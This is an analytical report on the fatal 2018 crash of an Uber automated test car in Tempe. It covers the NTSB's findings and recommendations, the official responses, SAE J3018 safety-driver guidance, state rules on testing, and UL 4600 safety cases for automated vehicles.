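# Safety standards for automated vehicles after the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

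## The Tempe crash, the NTSB's findings and the official response

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The ride-hailing company Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was operating the car, with an employee in the driver's seat. It was the first fatal crash of a test vehicle under the control of a developmental automated driving system. Developers at the time had few binding rules on how to supervise such tests, show that a vehicle was safe enough to run without a driver, or manage safety across a company. Voluntary standards now cover all three areas, and the official record only partly supports the claim, often made, that they resulted from the Tempe crash.

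An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task. SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives with varying amounts of help. Even at Level 2, where the car both steers and controls its speed, the human must watch the road constantly. Systems at Level 3 and above are ADSs. A Level 3 system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system requires no such person while it operates within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. Level 5 has no ODD limits. Uber was aiming for Level 4. Its ODD in Tempe covered routes it had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain and snow. Because the system was unfinished, a safety driver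 sat at the wheel to watch it and take over when needed.

Federal agencies and the states share responsibility for automated test cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. Its then chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the board does not write operating standards or certify anyone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles and acts on defects, while the states regulate drivers and the use of vehicles on their roads. Test cars do not fit this division well because the computer and the safety driver share the driving. SAE and UL (formerly Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation) write standards that are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

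### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

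| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and system action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and moving along the next lane |
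| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; emergency, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The sensors tracked the pedestrian throughout, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It predicted an object's path from the object's tracking history and the typical goal for its class (a vehicle in a lane, for example, will probably continue along it). Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the history. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series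 of new objects, each either stationary or about to travel along the lane it was in.

The design also did not account for jaywalking. The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the street. It could still have inferred from the victim's speed that she was crossing if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its training course prepared safety drivers for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

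The system did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then followed Uber's rules for emergencies. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and worked out another path, or while the safety driver took over. Uber added this delay because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake violently. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the system braked to its limit only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently.

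Under the system's limits, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The Tempe police calculated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that road. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, down from 44 mph. Most of that drop came from slowing for a right turn planned at the next junction, and the data leave it unclear whether the final slowdown started before the driver touched the steering wheel.

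The safety driver looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Records from the content provider showed that her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

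The NTSB thought an attentive driver could have stopped in time. It allowed that even a careful driver might have missed the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still coming out of a curve. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight and 243 feet away, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached the pedestrian. The evidence on visibility is somewhat weaker. A police officer driving at 5 mph spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet, but the officer knew there was someone to look for.

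### The brakes that were switched off, and the repairs

The Volvo came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a human drove but switched off whenever Uber's system was engaged. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for this. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Switching the features off broke no federal standard, since none required automatic emergency braking.

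Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph upper limit of the system's pedestrian function. In a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the same model of car also either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, which seems about right.

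Uber stopped road testing the next day and resumed on 20 December 2018 with a changed system:

- Volvo's warning and braking stayed on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system took priority.
- The software kept an object's tracking history when the classification changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Uber removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and raised the limit on build-up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.

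In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed this failure, but much weaker evidence that the software would avoid unfamiliar ones. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms without the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

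### Probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was visually distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. The board named three contributing factors at Uber ATG: "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators", and a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with automation complacency (a person's poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because it seldom fails). It attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture", the shared values, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organisation handles safety. The board also cited the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as contributing factors.

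The board named the driver's failure as the cause of the crash and the company's failures as contributing factors. It did not name the software faults in either category. The board believed that a developmental system will fail, and that the danger depends on the safeguards in place when it does. Uber's safeguard was one person. The company had removed the second employee from its cars and seldom checked on the one who remained.

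The NTSB does not assign legal blame. In July 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in an Arizona court and received three years of supervised probation.

### Six recommendations

The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations by letter to four recipients on 11 December 2019. The latest status of each recommendation comes from two NTSB web pages, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (updated on 21 April 2026) and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

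| Number | Recipient | Request | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make anyone who tests, or means to test, a developmental ADS on public roads submit a safety self-assessment report | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Set up continuing evaluation of those reports, and judge whether the plans contain suitable safeguards, including monitoring of the safety driver | Open, unacceptable response |
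| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application to test, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and measures to prevent crashes or limit their severity | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both of the measures put to Arizona | Closed 15 December 2020, acceptable action |
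| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Finish introducing a safety management system with safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The NTSB addressed none of its six recommendations to SAE or UL, though its report described SAE's 2015 guidelines for road tests and UL 4600, a standard for safety arguments that was then awaiting approval. Any influence the crash had on those standards therefore came by other means.

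### NHTSA's refusal

In a safety self-assessment report, a developer tells NHTSA how it approaches ADS safety. Federal guidance lists 12 topics for the report, from system safety to data recording. Submission is voluntary, and NHTSA does not evaluate the reports. When the NTSB finished its investigation, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Uber ATG submitted its report in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

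NHTSA (2020) declined both recommendations in a letter of 6 March, saying it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety. It said that, for now, the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and that requiring reports would not be appropriate "at this time". It promised to reconsider once understanding and consensus had grown. NHTSA asked the board to classify its response as acceptable, but the board classified it as unacceptable.

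The NTSB had already conceded much of the technical argument. Sumwalt told the Senate that a "vision test" for an ADS would be hard to devise. But the board drew the opposite conclusion, that somebody has to judge a developer's whole plan when no agreed measure exists. NTSB (2021) went further and called NHTSA's picture of companies completing rigorous safety analysis before testing on public roads "probably unrealistic". It cited the Tempe crash and a minor crash of an automated shuttle in Las Vegas, where the attendant on board had no easy access to the manual controls. NTSB (2023) repeated the complaint, and neither recommendation's status had changed.

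NHTSA's argument is stronger against H-19-48, on evaluating safety reports, than against H-19-47, on requiring them. An agency needs some standard to evaluate reports but not to collect them, and mandatory collection would at least have shown who was testing and with what safeguards. However, reports that nobody evaluates can lack detail, as many of the voluntary ones did, so H-19-47 would have achieved little without H-19-48.

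### Arizona and the other states

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the state did not change its rules. An executive order of 1 March 2018 required a written statement from companies testing with nobody on board. Companies with a person in the car had to meet only the conditions that applied to ordinary traffic. Uber's cars always carried someone, so the company had submitted nothing. In November 2019, other developers could still test in Arizona the same way Uber had. More than six years after the NTSB sent Arizona two recommendations, it still lists both as awaiting a response.

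The evidence that the crash changed official practice is stronger in Pennsylvania. The state's transportation department had no testing guidance when Uber began testing there. It published guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force responsible told investigators that the crash and the way Uber had tested significantly influenced it. Applicants had to describe how they would deal with tired or inattentive safety drivers. The scheme was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had applied, and the department asked each of them for more information before granting a permit.

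In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on ADS testing. The NTSB's recommendation to AAMVA, which the board soon closed as acceptable, asked the association only to inform and encourage the states. AAMVA's *Safe Testing and Deployment of Vehicles Equipped with ADS Guidelines* cover applications and permits for road tests, but each state decides whether to require them.

### Federal policy up to late 2026

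Since the Tempe crash, the federal government has done more to track crashes than to regulate testing. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The order gives the agency data it lacked in 2018, but the NTSB has found gaps. In two crashes of Ford cars with Level 2 systems, Ford had no mechanism for learning that a reportable crash had happened. The order also applies only after a crash, and in April 2026 the NTSB noted that there were still no federal safety risk management requirements for testing an ADS on public roads.

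NHTSA is preparing rules on how automated vehicles behave, its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans first to seek comment on a set of "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure each, and aims to finish before President Trump's current term ends. The rulemaking followed problems with vehicles already in service. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, had recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA is also removing requirements written for human drivers, and in June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles.

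The national strategy of 3 September 2026 combines both efforts in one plan. Its objectives include the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency, fewer regulatory barriers and more consistent rules, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

A competency test that included a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk could catch a fault like the one in Uber's software. But Morrison described standards that manufacturers could use to check whether the vehicles they were producing complied, whereas the Tempe car was a prototype that Uber expected to make mistakes. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to examine the safeguards around it, starting with the person in the driver's seat.

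## Supervising a road test with a safety driver: SAE J3018

SAE International issued guidance on supervising safety drivers before the Tempe crash, in its standard J3018, *Guidelines for Safe On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* (13 March 2015). The NTSB described this edition as giving an intermediate level of guidance on operator training and oversight, test routes, stages of software development and ways of disengaging the system. The standard set no performance criteria, and Uber was not required to follow it.

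SAE has revised J3018 twice. The September 2019 edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* (SAE International, 2019), was still an information report. The December 2020 edition (SAE International, 2020) is a recommended practice, though still voluntary. SAE International said it made the second revision to reclassify the document and to add a best practice on safety drivers from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. The 2020 edition appears to be the latest.

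The evidence that Tempe caused these revisions is circumstantial. Carmakers and SAE formed the consortium in April 2019, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International's *OEMs collaborate to develop automated vehicle safety driver procedures* (2019). Uber ATG, Daimler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota contributed to the best practice, which the consortium dated 8 November 2019, eleven days before the NTSB adopted its crash report. But the best practice never mentions the crash and cites NHTSA's guidance as its background. Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers* connects the 2019 revision with the scrutiny that followed Tempe, but it is a weak source. It confuses J3018 with J3016, and its claim that the 2015 edition largely ignored backup drivers conflicts with the NTSB's description.

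The procedure below follows the consortium's best practice, which is free, because SAE charges for J3018. Among other differences, the best practice covers only Levels 4 and 5, while J3018 also covers Level 3.

### Selecting and training drivers

AVSC (2019) recommends that safety drivers have at least three years' driving experience and no serious moving violation in the past three years. They should also pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal background check. Interviewers should look for people who like new technology but expect it to fail.

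Training then moves through stages, with written and practical tests along the way:

1. Trainees learn to handle the car manually, in the classroom and on a closed course, including evasive manoeuvres.
2. They study the ADS, its sensors and its limitations.
3. They supervise the ADS on a closed course while instructors introduce faults. Instructors should never do this on public roads.
4. They supervise it on public roads alongside experienced staff.

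Refresher courses follow, because drivers rarely get to practise emergency skills during ordinary tests.

Uber already did much of this. Its training lasted at least three weeks and combined classroom work, closed-course exercises with motorised dummies, written and driving tests, and road practice with a mentor. The driver in the crash had completed the programme, had supervised the car on that route 73 times, and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out her licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors, so better selection and training would probably not have prevented the crash.

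After the crash, Uber required at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before anyone operated a test car. The new course covered distraction, fatigue and communication between two operators.

### Routes, hours and the second operator

The 2015 version of J3018 already covered route selection, including starting on simple roads and widening the test area gradually. The consortium adds that a test team should agree on what system updates and test results mean before it designs a route. Uber's return to a 25 mph loop after the crash was a large step back in this progression. A car braking at 0.92 g stops from 25 mph in about 23 feet, compared with 70 feet from 44 mph.

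The consortium suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of ADS operation, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the system. It sets no maximum shift because it found no definitive research on safety drivers. It says companies should instead adapt federal limits for other transport workers, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots or 11 hours of driving for truckers carrying cargo.

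Before the crash, Uber allowed ten hours of driving and required a break after at most 4.5 hours. It later cut time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The new limits were stricter than the consortium's baseline. Long hours do not explain the Tempe crash, however, since the car had been on public roads for only 39 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

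Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, it merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody else was there to spot a hazard or notice that the operator was distracted. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second operator and gave that person the tablet.

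The consortium recommends two people during "early-stage testing", so a developer can remove one as the system matures. The timing is odd because drivers tend to monitor a system less well as its failures become rarer.

### Automation complacency and attention monitoring

The NTSB drew on decades of research into this problem. Researchers have found automation complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the board had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency depends on the complexity of the task as well as the failure rate. It is lower in simple tasks, which is another reason to doubt that Uber should have merged the two jobs. The board had also cited inattention and overreliance on automation in crashes of Level 2 cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

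Complacency is a less certain explanation for the Tempe driver's behaviour. The board called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, but also described her longest look away as deliberate. Her phone was already streaming the show when the car reached the public road, so nothing on that trip had lulled her into starting it. Complacency could have built up over her earlier trips, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any video of her before the crash. Whatever the cause, a test programme needs a way to detect that a driver has stopped watching the road.

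Uber could monitor its safety drivers through a camera that faced them, but managers seldom checked the recordings and usually did so only after someone reported a possible infraction. The video from the crash trip shows how much a review could have caught. While the car was moving, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

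After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver has looked away for several seconds. The consortium's looser recommendation calls for "some type of driver state monitoring and recording", with real-time warnings depending on the system under test. Without such warnings, companies should review trip data periodically. The recommendation does not specify how long a driver may look away or how often to review the data, so a company could keep a camera system much like Uber's old one and comply by checking the footage more regularly.

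### The time available to take over

The main duties the consortium gives safety drivers are to anticipate failures and to control the car when they happen. Uber told its drivers to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. In Tempe the system sounded its alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact, so avoiding the crash depended on the driver seeing the pedestrian without a warning.

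The time she had for this depends on how one accounts for braking. At 44 mph, the car covered about 64.5 feet per second. Braking at 0.92 g (29.6 feet per second squared), it would take 64.5 / 29.6, or about 2.2 seconds, to stop; the NTSB gives 2.1. It would travel 64.5² / (2 × 29.6), or about 70 feet, in that time.

The NTSB subtracted the full stopping time from the time to impact. The alternative is to subtract the stopping distance from the distance to the pedestrian, then divide the result by the car's speed.

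| Starting point | Distance to impact (feet) | Time to impact (seconds) | Time to react, NTSB method (seconds) | Time to react, distance method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car leaves the curve | 243 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ADS first detects the pedestrian | 350 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The distance method is better for this question. A braking car covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed in the same time, so subtracting the whole stopping time gives a braking point earlier than necessary. If the car had held a constant speed before braking, the two methods would differ by half the stopping time, or about 1.1 seconds. They differ here by about 0.8 seconds because of rounding and because the recorded times include the car's slight slowdown before impact. Both methods assume that the brakes reach full force immediately, which gives the driver slightly more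 time to react than in reality.

On either calculation, an attentive driver had a reasonable chance of stopping. An inattentive one with a gaze alarm would have had much less time. The driver looked down about six seconds before impact, so the delay before the alarm is critical:

| Alarm sounds after | Time to impact (seconds) | Time to react, NTSB method (seconds) | Time to react, distance method (seconds) |
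|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 seconds | 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 seconds | 2 | None | 0.9 |
| 5 seconds | 1 | None | None |

These figures assume a steady 44 mph. The driver would have had to look up, recognise the danger and brake within the time shown. About 19 minutes before the crash, when the system warned her that it was disengaging, she took three seconds to take control. That was a routine handover and only one observation, but with a similar delay, even the two-second alarm would have come too late for her to stop in time. Braking late could still have reduced the impact speed or given the pedestrian time to get clear.

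An alarm that waits several seconds is therefore a poor last defence against a crash like this one, but it is much more useful earlier in the trip. An alarm with a three-second delay would have sounded repeatedly in the last few minutes of the trip, and the monitoring system would have reported the 26.5-second look to a supervisor more than 20 minutes before the crash. Whether that report prevented the crash would have depended on how quickly the supervisor read it and acted.

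### Software changes and incidents

The consortium recommends that the support team confirm a new software version has passed component, integration and regression tests before it goes on the road. Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Drivers should get a briefing at least once a day on updates, known limitations, the route and the weather. Any change to the crew, vehicle or trip should restart the pre-trip checks.

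Uber taught drivers about the system's limitations in their second week of training, but an up-to-date list of them is more useful when the software keeps changing. The software in the Tempe crash, for example, was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A driver who has just been told about such a flaw has a reason to brake early instead of waiting to see whether the car will.

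After each trip, the crew should tell engineers what happened and document every unplanned intervention. Cars should also carry instructions for dealing with crashes, police and other emergency services, and companies should plan how to preserve data and file any legally required reports. Uber had some rules of this kind but did not always follow them. A supervisor reached the scene in Tempe immediately after the crash, but nobody at the company asked the driver to take the drug test its policy required.

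### What J3018 leaves out

J3018 does not cover remote safety drivers, who watch a test car from elsewhere. SAE International said too little was known about this kind of testing to provide even preliminary guidance, and planned to address it in a future edition. The standard also excludes Level 1 and 2 systems, closed-course tests, component tests, and simulation that is not used for training. It gives no guidance on collecting and keeping data about how the car or its driver performs, although SAE reminds users that they may need such data to investigate a crash.

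J3018 also has a weakness concerning the safety drivers it does cover. In Safe Autonomy's *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), the safety specialist Philip Koopman called the standard an excellent starting point but "a bit light" on measuring whether drivers reduce risk. In Koopman's view, it seems to be based on the assumption that training will make a road test acceptably safe. The Tempe crash supports this criticism, since Uber's driver had the training and still did not watch the road. Koopman still argued that every company testing on public roads should conform to J3018, and that states could endorse it instead of writing their own driver requirements.

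Koopman also recommended designing takeover controls to ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Even a vigilant driver cannot help if the car does not respond to the brake pedal or the button that disengages the ADS.

### Pennsylvania's rule on the second operator

Pennsylvania wrote its own requirements, and their connection to Tempe is much better documented than J3018's. Less than a month after the crash, the state's transportation department, PennDOT, announced an interim policy asking companies for a notice of testing and proof of a driver training programme (Occupational Health & Safety, *PennDOT Implements Automated Vehicle Safety Oversight Plan*, 2018). The fuller guidance, which its authors linked to Tempe, followed in July.

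That guidance required a second person in the car on roads with speed limits above 25 mph. A company that wanted to use only one safety driver on such roads had to submit a plan for enhanced driver training, according to Informed Infrastructure's *PennDOT Issues Guidance for Increased Safety Oversight of Highly Automated Vehicles*. Companies that complied received an authorisation letter valid for one year.

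The exception is hard to justify from the Tempe evidence, since more training does not replace a second operator. By late 2019, every company testing in Pennsylvania used two operators, including Uber, whose 25 mph loop required only one. PennDOT has since adopted guidelines and a certification process for driverless operation.

### Use of the standard in 2025 and 2026

It is hard to tell how many developers follow J3018. The consortium's members promised to support the best practice in their own operations, according to Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019), and Waymo joined the consortium in 2023. AVSC also publicised an audit in 2021, in which the certification company TÜV SÜD examined how the developer Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. But membership does not prove compliance, and the audit does not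 show current practice. Developers have made few recent public commitments to J3018 by name.

California regulates safety drivers directly. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor both the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. Its definition of a test driver does not refer to J3018, although it includes much of the same content.

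The DMV also stopped requiring companies to report every disengagement of the ADS. Critics had warned that such counts could tempt developers to keep a system engaged in risky situations. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the count included precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers made because the system failed to drive reliably. This should make it easier for companies to encourage early takeovers, though the new rule relies on them to classify failures honestly.

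When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025, employees supervised from the front passenger seat with a finger on a kill switch. They would not qualify as in-vehicle fallback test drivers under SAE's definition, which requires someone who can steer, brake, accelerate and change gear with the car's controls. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* argued that the arrangement was more for appearances than for safety.

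In September 2025 Tesla began putting monitors in the driver's seat. According to Teslarati, the company said it did so only for trips involving highways, as "a self-imposed cautious first step". Burnett noted in *Tesla moves its robotaxi monitors to the driver's seat* that the change coincided with a Texas law tightening oversight of automated vehicles, and Electrek suspected that the law was the real reason. Both explanations could be true. But if full controls make a monitor safer on highways, they should also help on city streets, since Uber's car was travelling at only 44 mph.

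Tesla was testing robotaxis without safety drivers by December 2025, according to *Tesla Robotaxis Now Testing Without Safety Drivers* (Feder, 2025). J3018 has no guidance for supervising such tests remotely, but California's new rules require a company testing without a driver to describe how it trains its remote staff and how long signals take to travel between them and the car.

Level 2 systems in passenger services are another gap. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Tesla opposed any restriction on their use by ride-hailing companies, arguing that limits would conflict with current practice and deprive Californians of safety benefits. A driver supervising such a system must stay as alert as a safety driver in a prototype, but does not have to be selected, trained or monitored as J3018 recommends.

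## Building and assessing a safety case: UL 4600

Before a developer removes the safety driver, it has to show that the vehicle is safe enough to drive alone. Deaths are so rare that a test fleet cannot prove much by driving a long distance and counting crashes.

### Why test miles are not enough

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile and deaths occur independently, the probability of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, assessors can therefore use what statisticians call the rule of three to rule out, with 95% confidence, a death rate above 3/n.

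US traffic crashes killed 1.10 people per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). To show that it was no worse than the 2025 average, a fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.10 / 100 million), or about 273 million, miles without a death. The requirement grows as the death rate falls, so the 2024 rate would require only 252 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles, but the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the half-year. If the fleet had one death, it would need about 431 million miles at the 2025 rate.

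Uber's cars had driven far less than these distances. They passed 2 million miles in September 2017 and were adding a million every 100 days, according to Streetsblog USA's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren’t Safer Than Human Drivers* (2018). At that pace, they would have needed about 75 years to drive 273 million miles.

Most safe fleets would also fail the test. A fleet with the average death rate has only a 5% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death, and one with half that rate has a 22% chance. The average is also only a rough benchmark, because it covers all roads, weather and drivers, while an ADS operates only within its ODD.

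Miles driven with a safety driver on board measure the combined performance of the driver and the ADS rather than the ADS alone. After a software change, earlier miles count as evidence only if the developer can argue that the change did not affect the behaviour in question.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates gives results sooner. One comparison in Waymo's published data lists 5 pedestrian crashes with reported injuries, against 66 expected from its human benchmark. But Waymo needed cars in service to collect this data, and a developer deciding whether to remove its first safety driver has none. In December 2018 the NTSB told the Department of Transportation that on-road testing of new technology "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and that developers should define system safety before on-road pilots.

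### The standard's history and its link to Tempe

UL 4600 covers safety cases, the alternative to counting miles. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This definition comes from a British defence standard. Makers of medical devices such as infusion pumps also use safety cases.

UL issued a draft of UL 4600 in March 2019 and the first edition on 1 April 2020. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), focused on light passenger and cargo vehicles. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on hazards, sensors, object tracking and assessment. The third edition added trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It appears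 to be the latest, since the American National Standards Institute's store listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent edition in June 2026.

The evidence that the Tempe crash led to UL 4600 is mostly timing. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces the project to a UL event on 26 April 2018, just over a month after the crash. Mike Wagner, who ran the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke there about automated vehicles, and Deborah Prince of UL then approached Wagner about writing a standard. The article mentions the crash only to date the event. Koopman, Edge Case Research's chief technology officer, was the standard's primary author, according to *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). Neither Koopman's comments in the article nor Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety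 standard* mention Tempe.

Uber's head of safety, Nat Beuse, was an early member of the 31-person panel that approved UL 4600. Beuse said Uber had "a lot to contribute" because it was already working on a safety case, and Uber published its framework in July 2019, nine months before the standard's first edition. The standard's publisher later promoted an article about Uber's recovery under the heading *UL 4600 Plays Key Role in Uber's Safety Culture* (2021). The publisher had an interest in crediting its own standard, and the dates suggest that Uber's reforms also influenced the standard.

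UL 4600 would not have given Uber instructions for running its tests in Tempe. The NTSB noted in 2019 that the standard focused on Level 4 and 5 production vehicles, and did not expect it to provide comprehensive guidance for testing. The current edition is still written for vehicles that operate without human supervision.

### Claims, prompts and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle. Uber's was that "our vehicles are sufficiently safe to be on public roads". The developer divides the claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a design analysis, a test result or a training record. The developer also gives an argument for why the evidence supports each claim and why the narrower claims together establish the broader one.

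The main risk is leaving something out, and most of UL 4600's 281-page first edition consists of lists meant to prevent this. Each clause states a requirement, followed by prompts graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompts cover topics ranging from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre marks on fresh black tarmac. The third edition added prompts about the aftermath of a crash, such as a vehicle left in an unsafe position, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). Developers can skip topics that do not apply to their vehicle.

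For each hazard, the developer estimates the risk, reduces it and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600 counts both harm to people and property damage as losses. It does not set an acceptable level of risk, and defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk "as defined by the safety case". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this lets the author of the case decide what "safe" means. A developer could choose a weak definition that only people who read the case would know about.

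UL 4600 has separate clauses for machine learning because nobody can check a trained network line by line like ordinary code. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the draft standard, a developer who claims that perception works acceptably must report at least the rates of false negatives (missed objects) and false positives (detections of objects that are not there). The standard does not prescribe a particular test. These two rates alone might not have revealed the problem in Tempe, where the car detected the pedestrian but kept reclassifying her. A useful safety case would also have needed to include measurements of how often classifications changed and how those changes affected the predicted path.

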